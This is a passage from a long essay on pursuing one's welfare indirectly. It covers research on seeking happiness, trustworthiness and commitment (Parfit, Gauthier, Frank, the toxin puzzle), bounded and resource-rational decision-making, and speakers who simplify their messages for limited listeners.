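Objective hedonism could still be correct as a standard, since he would be changing his beliefs in order to meet it. But he would no longer pass Railton's own test for having happiness as his overriding aim, because he would keep acting the same way even if doing so made him less happy. His happiness would explain how he came to have his new aims, but it would not be what he ultimately acts for.

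### Experiments on trying to be happy

Mill generalised from his own experience. Jonathan Schooler, Dan Ariely and George Loewenstein tested the idea in 2003 by playing people Stravinsky's *The Rite of Spring*, which is neither clearly pleasant nor clearly unpleasant to most listeners. Participants who were told to try to feel as happy as possible while listening reported a less positive mood than those who listened without that instruction. The result fits Mill's remark about attention, but the evidence is limited because the researchers reported the experiment only in a book chapter, and trying to feel happy may be unusually frustrating with that piece of music.

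Mauss, Tamir and colleagues (2011) proposed in *Can Seeking Happiness Make People Happy?* that valuing happiness can make people less happy by leading to disappointment. The more someone values happiness, the higher the standard she sets for her feelings, and the more likely she is to fall short of it. This effect should be strongest when things are going well, because she then can't blame her circumstances for not being happy.

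In their first study, women who valued happiness more reported less of it, but only if their lives were fairly free of stress. In the second, women read one of two invented articles and then watched either a happy or a sad film clip. One article described the benefits of feeling as much happiness as possible from moment to moment. Women who read it reacted less positively to the happy clip than those who read the other article, and were more disappointed with their feelings. The article made no such difference to women who watched the sad clip. Because the researchers assigned the articles at random, this experiment is better evidence of cause and effect than the first study.

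Two more studies bear on Railton's point about attachment. Mauss, Savino and colleagues (2012) asked a large community sample to report their loneliness daily, and found that people who valued happiness more were lonelier, particularly after stressful events. In the second study, an experiment, encouraging people to value happiness increased the loneliness they reported. The researchers also measured progesterone in saliva as a hormonal sign of social connection.

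Later work suggests that these studies combined two different things. Most of them used a seven-item questionnaire to measure how much people value happiness. *Unpacking the Pursuit of Happiness* (Zerwas, Ford and colleagues, 2024) analysed answers from 1,815 participants across five samples. It distinguished aspiring to happiness, which means regarding it as a very important goal, from concern about happiness, which means judging how happy one is. Someone high in concern would agree, for example, that she worries about her happiness even when she feels happy.

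Zerwas and colleagues also dropped an item from the old questionnaire, "I would like to be happier than I generally am." Unhappy people would agree with it whatever their attitude to happiness, so it may have exaggerated the earlier correlations. They added two items about worry and distress at not feeling happy. They then correlated each trait with a combined measure of life satisfaction, psychological well-being and freedom from depressive symptoms. A correlation of −1 would mean that well-being falls in an exact straight line as the trait increases, and 0 would mean that there is no linear relationship.

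| Sample | Concern about happiness | Aspiring to happiness |
|---|---|---|
| Denver residents (312) | −0.58 | −0.20 |
| Women in the Berkeley area (159) | −0.43 | 0.01 |
| Online workers in the US and Canada (301) | −0.28 | 0.05 |
| Pooled estimate | −0.44 | −0.05 |

The pattern was much the same in the two samples followed up six months later. When the researchers controlled for concern, people who aspired more to happiness had somewhat better well-being.

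To find out how concern might do harm, Zerwas and colleagues asked the Berkeley women to pick the best event of each day for eight days and say how they felt about their reaction to it. Women who were more concerned about happiness were more often disappointed or otherwise unhappy with their own feelings, and those who reacted this way had lower well-being six months after the study began. Happiness is an unusual goal because being disappointed with how happy one feels itself makes one less happy, whereas a student who is disappointed with her grade may work harder and get a better one.

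A serious weakness of this evidence is that the researchers did not manipulate concern or measure changes in well-being over the six months. Unhappiness may lead people to worry about their happiness, rather than the worry making them unhappy. A general tendency to worry also explains part of the pattern. Controlling for it removed four of the twenty associations between concern and well-being, including the one for overall well-being among the online workers.

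Other studies suggest that how people pursue happiness matters. Some people plan their days around activities they expect to enjoy, which psychologists call prioritising positivity. A replication study, *Valuing Happiness is Not a Good Way of Pursuing Happiness*, supported the contrast between this habit, which is associated with greater well-being, and valuing happiness. Among the Spanish women studied in *Psychological inflexibility and valuing happiness*, those who valued happiness more had more negative emotions, but the researchers found no significant overall effect on the other two measures of well-being.

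*How to be happy from east to west* (Zhang, Mahmoodi Kahriz and colleagues, 2024) associates higher well-being with pursuing happiness in sociable, feasible and flexible ways. Earlier research found that valuing happiness goes with greater well-being in Russia and East Asia, where people tend to define happiness in more social terms. Pressure from others may also encourage people to judge their feelings. *Perceiving societal pressure to be happy is linked to poor well-being* reports a survey of 7,443 people in 40 countries. Those who felt more pressure to be happy had worse well-being on average, and the relationship was stronger in happier countries.

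The research supports Sidgwick more than Mill. Wanting happiness and planning for it appear to be mostly harmless on average, while judging one's happiness at the moment of enjoyment may reduce it. The stronger claim about attachment also looks doubtful. One of the four items measuring aspiration to happiness says that things in life matter only so far as they affect one's own happiness, and people who scored highly on the four items were not reliably worse off. However, people may agree with a sentence in a questionnaire without living by it. The results also suggest that a sophisticated hedonist should review his way of life occasionally, perhaps once a year, and not while he is enjoying himself.

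### Being trusted

A person cannot stop others from predicting what she will do, and this gives her a reason to pursue her welfare indirectly. The reason does not depend on any theory of happiness, and it applies equally to firms and governments.

Parfit imagined a man whose car breaks down in a desert at midnight. He stops the only other driver and promises her a large reward if she takes him home, where he keeps his money. But he never does what he believes will be worse for him, so once he is home he will have no reason to pay. He is also a hopeless liar, so the driver can tell that he won't pay and leaves him there for the night. If he were someone who kept promises even at a loss, she would have driven him home.

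He can't solve the problem by deciding on the spot to keep his promise. He knows that paying will be worse for him and that he never does what will be worse for him, so he knows he will not pay. Parfit argued that nobody can decide to do something he knows he will not do.

Reputation gives even a never self-denying person a reason to keep many promises. A shopkeeper who cheats a regular customer may lose years of business, so honesty can be best for him each time, and he can discover this by asking what would benefit him most. Commitment matters when reputation gives too little reason to keep a promise. The man in the desert will never see the driver again, and nobody else will hear whether he paid. Someone who tips well in a distant restaurant he will never revisit is in a similar position.

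An agent would do even better by seeming trustworthy while remaining ready to cheat, so the case for real trustworthiness depends on how well people can detect pretence.

### Constrained maximisation

The philosopher David Gauthier made this dependence precise in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He compared two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser does whatever will bring her the greatest expected utility, given what others do. A constrained maximiser keeps mutually beneficial agreements even when she could gain by cheating, but only with people she expects to keep them too. Gauthier thought that people are "translucent", meaning that others can read their intentions imperfectly, but better than by guessing.

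Suppose that pairs of strangers agree to exchange goods by post, and each person must decide whether to send a parcel before knowing whether the other has. If both send, each gets 3. If neither does, each gets 1. If only one does, he gets 0 and the person who cheated him gets 5. Whatever the other person does, each does better by keeping his goods, since he gets 5 rather than 3 if the other sends and 1 rather than 0 if the other doesn't.

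Half the population are constrained maximisers, or cooperators for short, and the rest are defectors. When two cooperators meet, they recognise each other with probability p and both send their goods. Otherwise both hold back. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector deceives her with probability q and gets her goods for nothing. Otherwise both hold back. Two defectors never trade. The expected payoffs are:

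Cooperator: ½ × [3p + 1 × (1 − p)] + ½ × [0 × q + 1 × (1 − q)] = 1 + p − q/2

Defector: ½ × [5q + 1 × (1 − q)] + ½ × 1 = 1 + 2q

Cooperators do better than defectors when p − q/2 is greater than 2q, that is, when p/q is greater than 2.5. Here p is the probability that cooperators recognise each other, and q is the probability that a defector deceives a cooperator. If p is 80% and q is 20%, a cooperator's expected payoff is 1.7 and a defector's is 1.4. If defectors learn to deceive cooperators 40% of the time, a cooperator's expected payoff falls to 1.6 and a defector's rises to 1.8.

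The threshold also depends on how many cooperators there are. If their share of the population is r, p/q must exceed (1 + 3r)/2r. The ratio must be greater than 6.5 when one person in ten is a cooperator, because cooperators then seldom meet anyone worth trusting, but only greater than about 2.1 when nine in ten are. Being trustworthy can therefore benefit even someone who cares only about her own welfare, but only if people are good enough judges of one another and there are enough cooperators to meet.

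### Emotions as commitments

People rarely calculate which disposition would serve them best. The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that emotions such as guilt, anger and love often give people dispositions that benefit them. In one of his examples, a thief considers stealing a man's $200 briefcase. The owner would lose $300 in earnings by taking a day off to go to court, so a thief who thinks him purely calculating can expect to get away with it. If the owner is known for his temper and would go to court out of anger, the thief is likely to leave the briefcase alone. The owner's readiness to act against his interests after a theft therefore makes a theft less likely.

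Guilt works similarly for promises. Someone who would feel terrible about cheating has a reason to be honest even when nobody could find out, which makes her a good partner for a venture that depends on trust. Frank thought such feelings could benefit people only if others could detect them. Blushing, facial expressions and tone of voice are useful signs because they are hard to control.

Frank also explained why cheats do not disappear. When nearly everyone is honest, people stop checking, and a cheat can do well. As cheats become common, checking becomes worth the effort, and honest people can find each other. He therefore expected a mixture of honest people and cheats. In an experiment Frank published with Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan in 1993, students talked in small groups for half an hour and then predicted who would cooperate in a game like the exchange of parcels. Their predictions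 were better than chance, though they made many errors. This result supports the idea that people are translucent, but students who have just had a friendly conversation may be easier to read than a practised swindler.

According to Frank, a man who loses a day's pay over a briefcase has not miscalculated. His anger does not benefit him that day, but the loss is a drawback of a temperament that usually protects him.

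### The toxin puzzle

Showing that a disposition is useful does not show that each act it leads to is rational. The philosopher Gregory Kavka separated the two questions in a 1983 article, *The Toxin Puzzle*. A billionaire offers someone $1 million if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check her intention, and the money will be in her account by the next morning, hers to keep whether or not she drinks. The rules forbid tricks such as hypnosis, or a side bet that would give her a reason to drink.

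She would gladly drink the toxin if that were required to get the $1 million, since she would be ill for just a day. But by the afternoon she will either have the money or not, and drinking will only make her ill. Because she knows this in advance, it is hard to see how she could sincerely intend to drink. Kavka concluded that intentions depend on a person's reasons for the act, not on the benefits of having the intention.

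The man in the desert has the same problem. He needs to intend to pay, but will have no reason to pay when the time comes. A government that hopes to prevent a nuclear attack by intending to retaliate also has this problem if retaliating would be pointless after an attack.

Gauthier replied that it is rational to drink the toxin. He thought people should assess whole courses of action and then carry out the one they have chosen, provided it still leaves them better off than if they had never adopted it. Someone who intends to drink and then does so gets $1 million and a day's illness, while someone who never intends to drink gets nothing. A person who intended to drink and then didn't would do best, but someone who plans to back out doesn't have the intention in the first place.

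Edward McClennen reached a similar conclusion in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), where he defended what he called resolute choice. Many theorists hold that a careful planner should predict what she will want to do later and adopt only plans she will then be willing to follow. If she expects to spend her savings on impulse, she may pay a fee to lock them away. A resolute person decides to save and then does so because that was her plan, so she avoids the fee. McClennen argued that if resolute people do better by their own standards, it is odd to call them irrational. The graduate who refused any job worse than one she had already turned down was resolute in a limited way, since she let her earlier choices restrict her later ones.

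### Whether useful dispositions justify acts

Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, argued that Gauthier's position has unacceptable consequences. In his example, two people live on a desert island. One has a bomb and always carries out his threats, and he uses this to enslave the other. The slave's best way out is to become someone who always ignores threats and to make this known. He does so and wins his freedom. Then, in a careless moment, the man with the bomb threatens to blow up the island unless he gets a coconut.

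Gauthier at first held that it is rational to act on a disposition if one had good reason to acquire it, which implies that the former slave should refuse and die. He later added that the person must still have reason to think that acquiring the disposition made his life go better. The former slave seems to fail this condition, because his disposition is about to kill him. But Parfit changed the story so that the same disposition had saved the man's life some time ago. It has then made his life go better on the whole, so even the revised view implies that he should die over a coconut. This is hard to believe, especially if he is about to be rescued.

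Parfit suggested that Gauthier could say instead that it is rational to act on a disposition only while it benefits the agent to have it. On this view, the former slave should hand over the coconut. However, the man from the desert should refuse to pay once he is home, unless he is negotiating another agreement, and nobody should drink the toxin after the money has arrived. The restriction avoids the absurd cases, but it also removes the argument for keeping a promise that one could safely break.

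Gauthier and Parfit also disagreed about the man who took the drug. Gauthier replied that the man's wild behaviour was rational because it convinced the robber that threats were useless. Parfit then supposed that the robber had watched the man take the drug and knew what it did. In that case the man would achieve nothing by burning his own manuscripts, but on Gauthier's view burning them would still be rational, because it comes from a useful disposition.

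Gauthier also argued that people who accept his view will do better than people who accept the standard self-interest theory. Parfit doubted this, since the standard theory also implies that people should become trustworthy if they can. He added that even if they did do better, this would not show that Gauthier's view is correct. The benefits of a belief may be a reason to acquire it, but they are not evidence that it is true, as the dying man's visit to the hypnotist illustrates.

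Parfit's objections seem to refute the claim that a useful disposition makes every act that comes from it rational. McClennen's position is harder to dismiss in cases like the toxin, where the person foresaw the harm and accepted it as part of a plan that turned out as expected. The coconut case is different because the slave hoped never to face such a threat.

The dispute matters more for judging behaviour than for explaining it. Gauthier and Parfit would both expect a trustworthy man to pay the driver when he gets home, and both could explain the payment by the benefits of being trustworthy. They would disagree only about whether paying her was rational.

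## The view that agents optimise within limits on thinking

Parfit's writer and the man in the desert would have reason to pursue their welfare indirectly even if they could think instantly and without effort. Real agents need time and attention to work out the best act. They could have used both for something else, and the chance to act may pass before they finish. Some theorists therefore argue that crude rules, habits and early guesses are often resource-rational, meaning that they make the best use of limited time, memory and computation.

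### Simon and the first good enough option

The economist Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), objected to models in which a person knows what every option may lead to, ranks all the outcomes consistently and calculates which option is best. He saw no evidence that people make such calculations in choices of any complexity.

One of Herbert Simon's examples is a man selling a house. Offers arrive one at a time, and the seller must accept or reject each before he sees the next. He has decided that $15,000 is acceptable, so he takes the first offer of at least that much. Simon called this threshold an aspiration level. It tends to rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are scarce, so the seller is unlikely to wait forever. In 1956 Simon used the word "satisfice" for choosing an option that is good enough.

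Looking for a good enough option can take far less computation than looking for the best one. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ different sequences. By looking for a clearly winning line instead of the best one, he could choose a move in each of two test positions after examining fewer than 100 sequences.

Simon also worked out what the seller should do if he knew the probabilities of all future offers. He should accept an offer only if it is at least as high as the price he can expect by waiting. Suppose he must sell by tomorrow, when the only offer is equally likely to be $14,000 or $18,000. He can expect $16,000 by waiting, so he should refuse anything lower today. If he had a month, he would have to work backwards from the last day, using the probabilities of each day's offers. A seller without this information can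 start with a high price and adjust it as he sees what buyers offer.

One could describe this seller as an optimiser who takes the cost of searching into account. Simon resisted that description, because people generally don't know what a further search would cost them. Later theorists have been more willing to accept it. *Resource-rational analysis* (2020), by the psychologists Lieder and Griffiths, cites a 2011 result by Andrew Caplin and colleagues, who showed that satisficing with an adjustable aspiration level is the best strategy for some problems where information is costly.

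### Judging programs instead of moves

The computer scientists Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), asked what designers should aim for when they build a machine with limited computing power. They compared four standards, which a chess computer can illustrate:

- Perfect rationality: the computer is an idealised optimiser.
- Calculative rationality: it eventually finds the move that was best when it began thinking, though it may take 10⁵⁰ times too long.
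- Metalevel rationality: for each move, it carries out whichever calculations lead to the best result, allowing for the time they take.
- Bounded optimality: it runs a program that performs at least as well, in the situations it is likely to face, as any other program the machine could run.

No machine can be perfectly rational in a complicated environment. A calculatively rational machine eventually works out what would have been the best choice when it started, but the answer may come too late to be useful. Metalevel rationality, which means choosing the best calculations to do before acting, looks more promising. The statistician I. J. Good proposed a similar standard in 1971: maximising expected utility after allowing for the time and effort spent deliberating. But finding the best calculations for every move requires further calculations.

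Bounded optimality avoids this demand because it applies to the whole program. One of the programs a given machine can run must be the best, so the machine can meet the standard.

The best program need not be the one that gives the best answers. In an example from Russell and Subramanian, a machine must respond before a deadline that is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next ten seconds. It has three rules, which take two, five and seven seconds and give answers of quality 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 respectively. The seven-second rule finishes before the deadline only 30% of the time, so its expected quality is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The five-second rule does so 50% of the time, so its expected quality is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Running the two-second rule and then the five-second rule also gives 0.25, and no other sequence does better.

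A bounded-optimal program will therefore make some bad choices that a little more thought would have prevented. These mistakes, like the lost day's pay in Frank's briefcase example, are drawbacks of a method that does well overall.

### The value of checking

Lieder and Griffiths applied bounded optimality to people. In Lieder and Griffiths' formula, which I simplify here to its two main terms, the best method of thinking is

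h* = the method h that maximises E[u(result of h)] − E[cost of h]

where h is any method the agent's brain can carry out, u is utility, and E stands for the expected value. The cost includes the time and mental effort that the agent could have used for other decisions.

For example, suppose an agent can take option A, which is worth 10, or option B, which is equally likely to be worth 0 or 16. B has an expected value of 8, so A is better without further information. If the agent checks B first, it will take B only when B is worth 16. Its expected result is then 0.5 × 16 + 0.5 × 10 = 13, which is 3 more than taking A without checking. The agent should check if doing so uses up 2 of that value, which leaves 11, but not if it uses up 4, which leaves only 9.

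Suppose checking B reduces the agent's payoff by 4. The agent takes A, worth 10, without checking, and an observer later learns that B was worth 16. The observer sees a loss of 6 and calls the choice a mistake. He may even think the agent chose a dominated option, because free checking would give 16 instead of 10 when B is good, and 10 with or without checking when B is bad. But after subtracting the 4, checking gives 12 when B is good and 6 when B is bad, compared with a certain 10 from taking A unchecked, so neither option dominates the other.

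Someone who ignores the limits on an agent's thinking may also misjudge what the agent wants. Griffiths imagines a superintelligent machine watching humans, who cannot cure cancer or calculate the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. The machine would be wrong to infer that people don't want to do these things. Similarly, the strange behaviour of Griffiths's own small children makes sense to him only when he considers how toddlers think.

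The formula also predicts when an agent should think harder. If A and B were worth ten times as much and the check still subtracted 4 from the result, checking would raise the expected result by 30, so failing to check would be a real mistake.

### Anchoring as adjustment stopped early

When people estimate a number, their answers tend to stay close to a figure they have just considered. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known demonstration of this anchoring effect in 1974. They spun a wheel of fortune, rigged to stop at 10 or 65, and asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 for people who saw 10 and 45 for those who saw 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

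Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people start from an anchor and adjust their estimate too little. On the resource-rational account, stopping early can be the right thing to do. Suppose a woman's first guess is 40 points too high and each round of thought halves the remaining error. The first round removes 20 points, the second 10, the third 5 and the fourth 2.5. If a round of thought is as bad for her as 4 points of error, she should stop after the third, when her estimate is 5 points too high. By the same reasoning, a man who starts 40 points too low should stop when he is 5 points too low. Their answers differ by 10 points because of where they started, although neither should have thought for longer.

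In Lieder and Griffiths's model, a person repeatedly considers a random change to her estimate and is more likely to accept it if it improves the estimate. If she continued indefinitely, she would reach the conclusion that her evidence supports. Lieder, Griffiths, Quentin Huys and Noah Goodman tested the idea in two experiments published in 2018, in which they varied the penalties for time and for errors separately. People adjusted less from their starting estimate, or anchor, when the penalty for time was higher, and more when the penalty for errors was higher. This was true whether they generated the anchor themselves or the researchers supplied it.

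In 1997, Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler argued instead that considering an anchor brings to mind evidence that fits it. Someone who asks herself whether the figure could be 65% thinks of reasons why it might be high, and these influence her estimate. On this account, her error doesn't come from stopping too early, and more thinking of the same kind wouldn't necessarily reduce it. When the anchor doesn't come from an obviously random source, people may also take it as a hint from the experimenter.

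Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich found evidence for both adjustment and some other process. An American who doesn't know when George Washington became president may start from an anchor of 1776, when the Declaration of Independence was signed, and move to a later date. In their 2005 experiments, people paid for accuracy moved further from anchors they had thought of themselves, but not from anchors the researchers supplied. Joseph Simmons, Robyn LeBoeuf and Leif Nelson replied in 2010 that people often don't know which way to adjust from a supplied anchor. When people were confident about the direction, payment made them adjust further from supplied anchors too.

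Limits on time and effort therefore explain well how far people move from a sensible first guess. They explain the wheel of fortune result less well. Stopping early may be efficient, but it is harder to see why an efficient thinker would start from a random number rather than from what she knows about Africa.

### Keeping a goal without reconsidering it

People also persist with goals when something better becomes available. Economists often attribute this to the sunk-cost fallacy, in which people continue with a project because of what they have already spent on it, but people can become attached to a goal before they have spent anything. Holton, Niv and O'Reilly, in *The adaptive value of stubborn goals* (2025), describe an experiment by Junyi Chu and Laura Schulz in which people chose between two goals to pursue later. Some learned the costs before choosing and others only afterwards.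 Both adults and children who learned the costs afterwards tended to keep the goal they had chosen, although they had invested nothing in it.

Holton and colleagues argue that this stubbornness can be useful for three reasons. First, it saves thought. A woman who decides in the morning to make lasagne can ignore most of what she passes in the supermarket. If she reconsidered dinner in every aisle, she would have to think about many other recipes, and switching between them would also take effort. Her housemate can also buy the pasta on the way home, knowing that she won't have changed her mind.

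A fixed goal also protects her from temptation. In the morning she may prefer a home-cooked dinner, but want a takeaway when she is hungry and outside the restaurant. If she doesn't reconsider, the brief change in her preferences does no harm. Keeping to her goal in this way resembles McClennen's resolute choice, and it would benefit her even if thinking took no time or effort.

Finally, goals can motivate people when the real benefits are too distant or abstract to guide them. Holton and colleagues take an example from Sidgwick, in which people may play football to be healthy or to see their friends, but during the match they try to win. They would find it hard to decide where to kick the ball by asking what is best for their health.

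An agent that never reconsidered its goals would be stuck with ones that had become hopeless. Holton and colleagues suggest that people mainly monitor their current goal, perhaps by comparing its progress with an expected rate, and pay less attention to the alternatives. Animals appear to do something similar when they leave a feeding place that has become worse than the average they remember. In an experiment Holton and other colleagues published in 2024, participants worked towards one goal while the values of that goal and the alternatives changed. They increasingly ignored improvements in the alternatives, but still responded when their own goal lost value. The most committed participants were also the worst at reporting what they had seen of the alternatives.

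This pattern fits an agent that saves attention, but the participants sometimes lost rewards by not switching. The claim that persistence is beneficial therefore depends on conditions outside the laboratory, where there are more alternatives and stronger temptations. If that claim is right, people should persist more in those conditions. Holton and colleagues list as an open question whether people can adjust their commitment in this way.

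### Agents that are part of their world

A faster brain would make many of these shortcuts unnecessary. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) argue that any agent that is part of the world it is trying to change would still face other limits.

"Embedded Agency" contrasts two imaginary agents. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game, which he can see only through the screen and affect only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his mind, along with every other game he might be playing. Because he is outside the game, he can predict what will happen in it without having to think about himself.

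Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change, so she must be smaller than it, and her mind cannot contain an accurate, detailed model of it. An ideal reasoner would start with a large set of complete hypotheses about the world and rule out those that conflict with what it observes, but Emmy cannot store even one of them. More memory would not help, because it would also be part of the world she has to model.

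The best-known mathematical model of an agent like Alexei is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter developed. AIXI considers every environment that a computer could simulate, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. But no computer can run AIXI itself, because it has to be computationally more powerful than any of the environments it considers.

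Emmy's own choice is also a fact about her world, which causes a further difficulty. Suppose she can take either $5 or $10, and she knows herself well enough to be certain that she will take the $10. To calculate what she could expect if she took the $5, she might divide the probability that she takes it and gets a given result by the probability that she takes it. Both probabilities are zero, so the answer is undefined.

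Demski and Garrabrant also describe a simple program that searches for proofs about what it would gain from each choice. More search time makes its choice worse, because if it searches for long enough, it can prove that taking the $10 would give it nothing, so it takes the $5. The proof contains no error, because in standard logic any statement of the form "if I take the $10, then ..." is true when the program does not take the $10.

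These arguments show that an agent inside its world cannot be an idealised optimiser with respect to the whole of it, however intelligent it is. Emmy may still choose well in practice. She can use a crude model of the weather to decide whether to carry an umbrella, and she could play noughts and crosses perfectly.

### Deciding how long to think

The most common objection to the view is that deciding how long to think also takes thought. In the earlier example, checking brings a net gain of 1 after subtracting 2 for the effort. If working out whether to check takes effort worth another 1, no gain remains. The agent could first consider whether that calculation is worthwhile, but this would take thought too, and so on without end.

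Philosophers call this the regress problem. It would defeat the view if agents had to solve the formula before each decision. Lieder and Griffiths reply that people never have to solve it, because evolution, childhood development and learning have already given them methods that work fairly well. A person can therefore apply a simple rule without first proving that it is the best one. On this reply, the formula is a standard for judging methods of thinking, as total return is a standard for judging investments.

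*Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* (Thorstad 2022) discusses the regress and a second puzzle, in which good deliberation by a limited agent seems to lead to an irrational act. One response is to weaken the requirements of rationality. Another is to call an act rational whenever the deliberation behind it was. This resembles Gauthier's claim about useful dispositions and may face similar counterexamples. Thorstad prefers to assess the deliberation and the act separately, so that judging the deliberation does not settle whether the act was rational.

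Separating the levels seems right, and it helps with the regress, because an agent can use the best method available to it without ever having thought about methods. But the reply then depends on evolution or experience having supplied a good method. An old method may fail in a new situation, as may the lucky habit of the village shop's owner. Lieder and Griffiths accept that learning and evolution have limits, and do not expect people's methods to be perfect.

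### Finding the best limited method

A theorist who wants to predict the best method, or a designer who wants to build it, still has to find it. This may be harder than the original problem, since it involves comparing every program the machine could run across every situation it might face. The computer scientist Sanmay Das argues that designers will typically be unable to build an agent that is provably bounded-optimal, because the design problem is intractable. He adds that it is not obvious which situations they should expect the agent to face.

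Russell and Subramanian found optimal programs only for very simple machines, and thought the strict standard would be hard to meet in general. They proposed a looser one, under which a program is good enough if, on a machine faster by some fixed factor, it would match the best program for the original machine.

A faster machine can make the design problem much easier. Suppose a designer doesn't know how long a machine will have to answer. She can make it run a program suited to a deadline of one second, then others suited to two, four and eight seconds, and so on, keeping the best answer so far. In Russell and Subramanian's example, this sequence did better than the best program for the actual pattern of deadlines, provided it ran on a machine four times as fast.

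Lieder and Griffiths loosen the standard in another way, by asking which method is best given what the agent has been able to learn about its environment, rather than which is best in the actual environment. This is fairer to the agent, but the theorist must also estimate what the agent has been able to learn.

### Estimating the cost of thought

Researchers can seldom measure the cost of thinking directly, and often estimate it from the behaviour they want to explain. If the woman who starts 40 points too high stops after three rounds, they can infer that the cost of a round, for her, is equivalent to between 2.5 and 5 points of error. If she had stopped after two, they could have inferred a higher cost and still called her choice optimal.

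Lieder and Griffiths recommend a procedure that carries some of this risk. The researcher assumes certain mental limits, derives the best method given those limits, compares it with what people do, and revises the assumptions if the two don't match. But the revised limits have to be realistic given other evidence, and the researcher may still conclude that people fall short of the best method.

An estimated cost of thinking can also produce new predictions. If errors became twice as harmful to the woman, any cost between 2.5 and 5 would imply that she should think for exactly one more round. The later discussion of evidence considers how far such predictions can separate costly thought from ordinary error.

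Some predictions about how stakes affect choices have been fairly accurate. Suppose one lever pays out 70% of the time and another 30%. Always pulling the better lever wins 70% of the time, but people often divide their choices in roughly the same proportions as the payouts, which wins only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Edward Vul and colleagues showed in 2014 that this can result from imagining a single outcome before each choice. Doing so is the best policy when acting takes no more than three times as long as imagining, but not when the stakes are high enough. Other researchers have found that people move towards always choosing the better option as the rewards increase.

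The approach has also predicted a strategy that researchers had not noticed before. Lieder and colleagues used a computer to derive good strategies for choosing between bets whose payoffs people had to uncover one at a time. When the stakes were low and one outcome was much more likely than the rest, the best strategy was to look only at the payoffs for that outcome and take the first bet that paid enough. In a later experiment, people used this strategy on problems of this kind.

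People do not always match the models. In one set of planning tasks that Lieder and Griffiths describe, people achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between decision quality and time spent, but only about 55% of their steps matched the best strategy. In simple perceptual tasks, such as judging which way most of a group of dots are moving, people gather more evidence than is optimal under the model. The time and effort that thinking takes cannot by itself explain why they think for too long.

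Lieder and Griffiths wrote in 2020 that it was too early to say how resource-rational people are, and presented their approach as a way of building models, not as a finished theory of the mind. Researchers still disagree about how much to claim for the approach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, revised in December 2024, uses the term for a wide range of accounts, some describing how people choose and others recommending how they should. The 2025 work on stubborn goals treats saving thought as one of several benefits of persistence, and leaves open how well people adjust their persistence to their circumstances.

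## The view that agents simplify because listeners are limited

Lieder and Griffiths asked how an agent can best use its own time and attention, but speakers also use other people's. A doctor needs her patients to take the right pills, and a ranger needs walkers to stay off a dangerous path, so both depend on what their listeners choose. Those listeners are usually bounded, with limited attention, memory, vocabulary or background knowledge. Some economists and cognitive scientists have therefore modelled speakers who do best by saying something less accurate than what they know. The argument applies whether the speaker's aim is her own welfare, other people's or something else, as long as she achieves it through the listener's choices.

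### Accurate beliefs and good choices

The epistemic utility of a message is how accurate it makes the listener's beliefs, and its decision-theoretic utility is how good it makes the listener's choices.

In *Rational Communication in Multi-Agent Environments* (2001), the computer scientists Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee treated speaking as an act like any other. They defined the expected utility of a message as the change that sending it makes to the speaker's expected utility. In one example, two agents are putting together a bicycle from parts scattered around a garage. If one tells the other where the front wheel is, they will finish sooner. If it mentions the temperature at the centre of Alpha Centauri instead, the other's beliefs become more accurate, but neither will do anything differently, so the message has no value.

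The main example involves two robots on a joint mission. The first robot can see two observation points. The nearer one offers information worth 2, with a travel penalty of 1 for the first robot, and the farther one offers information worth 4, with a penalty of 2. The second robot is close to the better point, but trees probably block its view, so it has a 90% chance of staying where it is. The first robot tries to maximise the information they collect between them, minus its own travel penalty. If it sends no message, it should go to the better point itself, for a result of 4 − 2 = 2. If it tells the second robot about that point, the second robot will go there and the first can visit the nearer one, for a result of 2 + 4 − 1 = 5, so the message is worth 3.

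Now suppose there is only a 50% chance that the second robot understands the message, and the first must set off without knowing whether the second understood. The second robot goes to the better point with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. The first robot can then expect 2 − 1 + 0.55 × 4 = 3.2 from visiting the nearer point, so the same message is worth only 1.2. A vaguer message could be worth more if the second robot were more likely to understand it.

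### Ways of being less accurate

Speakers can simplify in several ways. Suppose a ranger is warning walkers about a shore path that the sea covers at high tide:

- Omission: she mentions the tide, but not the loose rocks beyond the point where the walkers plan to turn back.
- Rounding: the sea will reach the path at 4:52, and she says "ten to five".
- Coarse categories: she describes the path as open, risky or closed, instead of giving the depth of the water.
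- Exaggeration: she says that the sea comes in "in seconds", when it takes ten minutes.
- A false but useful rule: she says that the path is never safe after lunch, although on many afternoons it is.

Her omission and her coarse categories leave her account incomplete but true. The rounded time is false only if a walker takes it to be exact, which few would. Exaggeration can be harmless for a similar reason. In *Evolutionary dynamics of hyperbolic language*, the biologist Krieger (2023) calls it honest when the speaker does not expect the listener to believe the literal claim. Someone who complains that it took a million years to get a table at a restaurant is conveying how the wait felt. The ranger's rule, by contrast, works only if walkers believe something false.

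### How many categories to use

A calculation shows why a considerate speaker might use coarse categories. Suppose a woman can see how full a water tank is, and a colleague in another building needs to know. The level is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 (empty) and 1 (full). She divides this range into k equal categories and tells him which one the level is in. He acts as if the level were at the midpoint of that category, and his loss is the square of his error.

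Each category is 1/k wide. The average squared distance between the midpoint of an interval and a random point in it is the squared width divided by 12, so his expected loss is 1/(12k²). Doubling the number of categories cuts the loss to a quarter.

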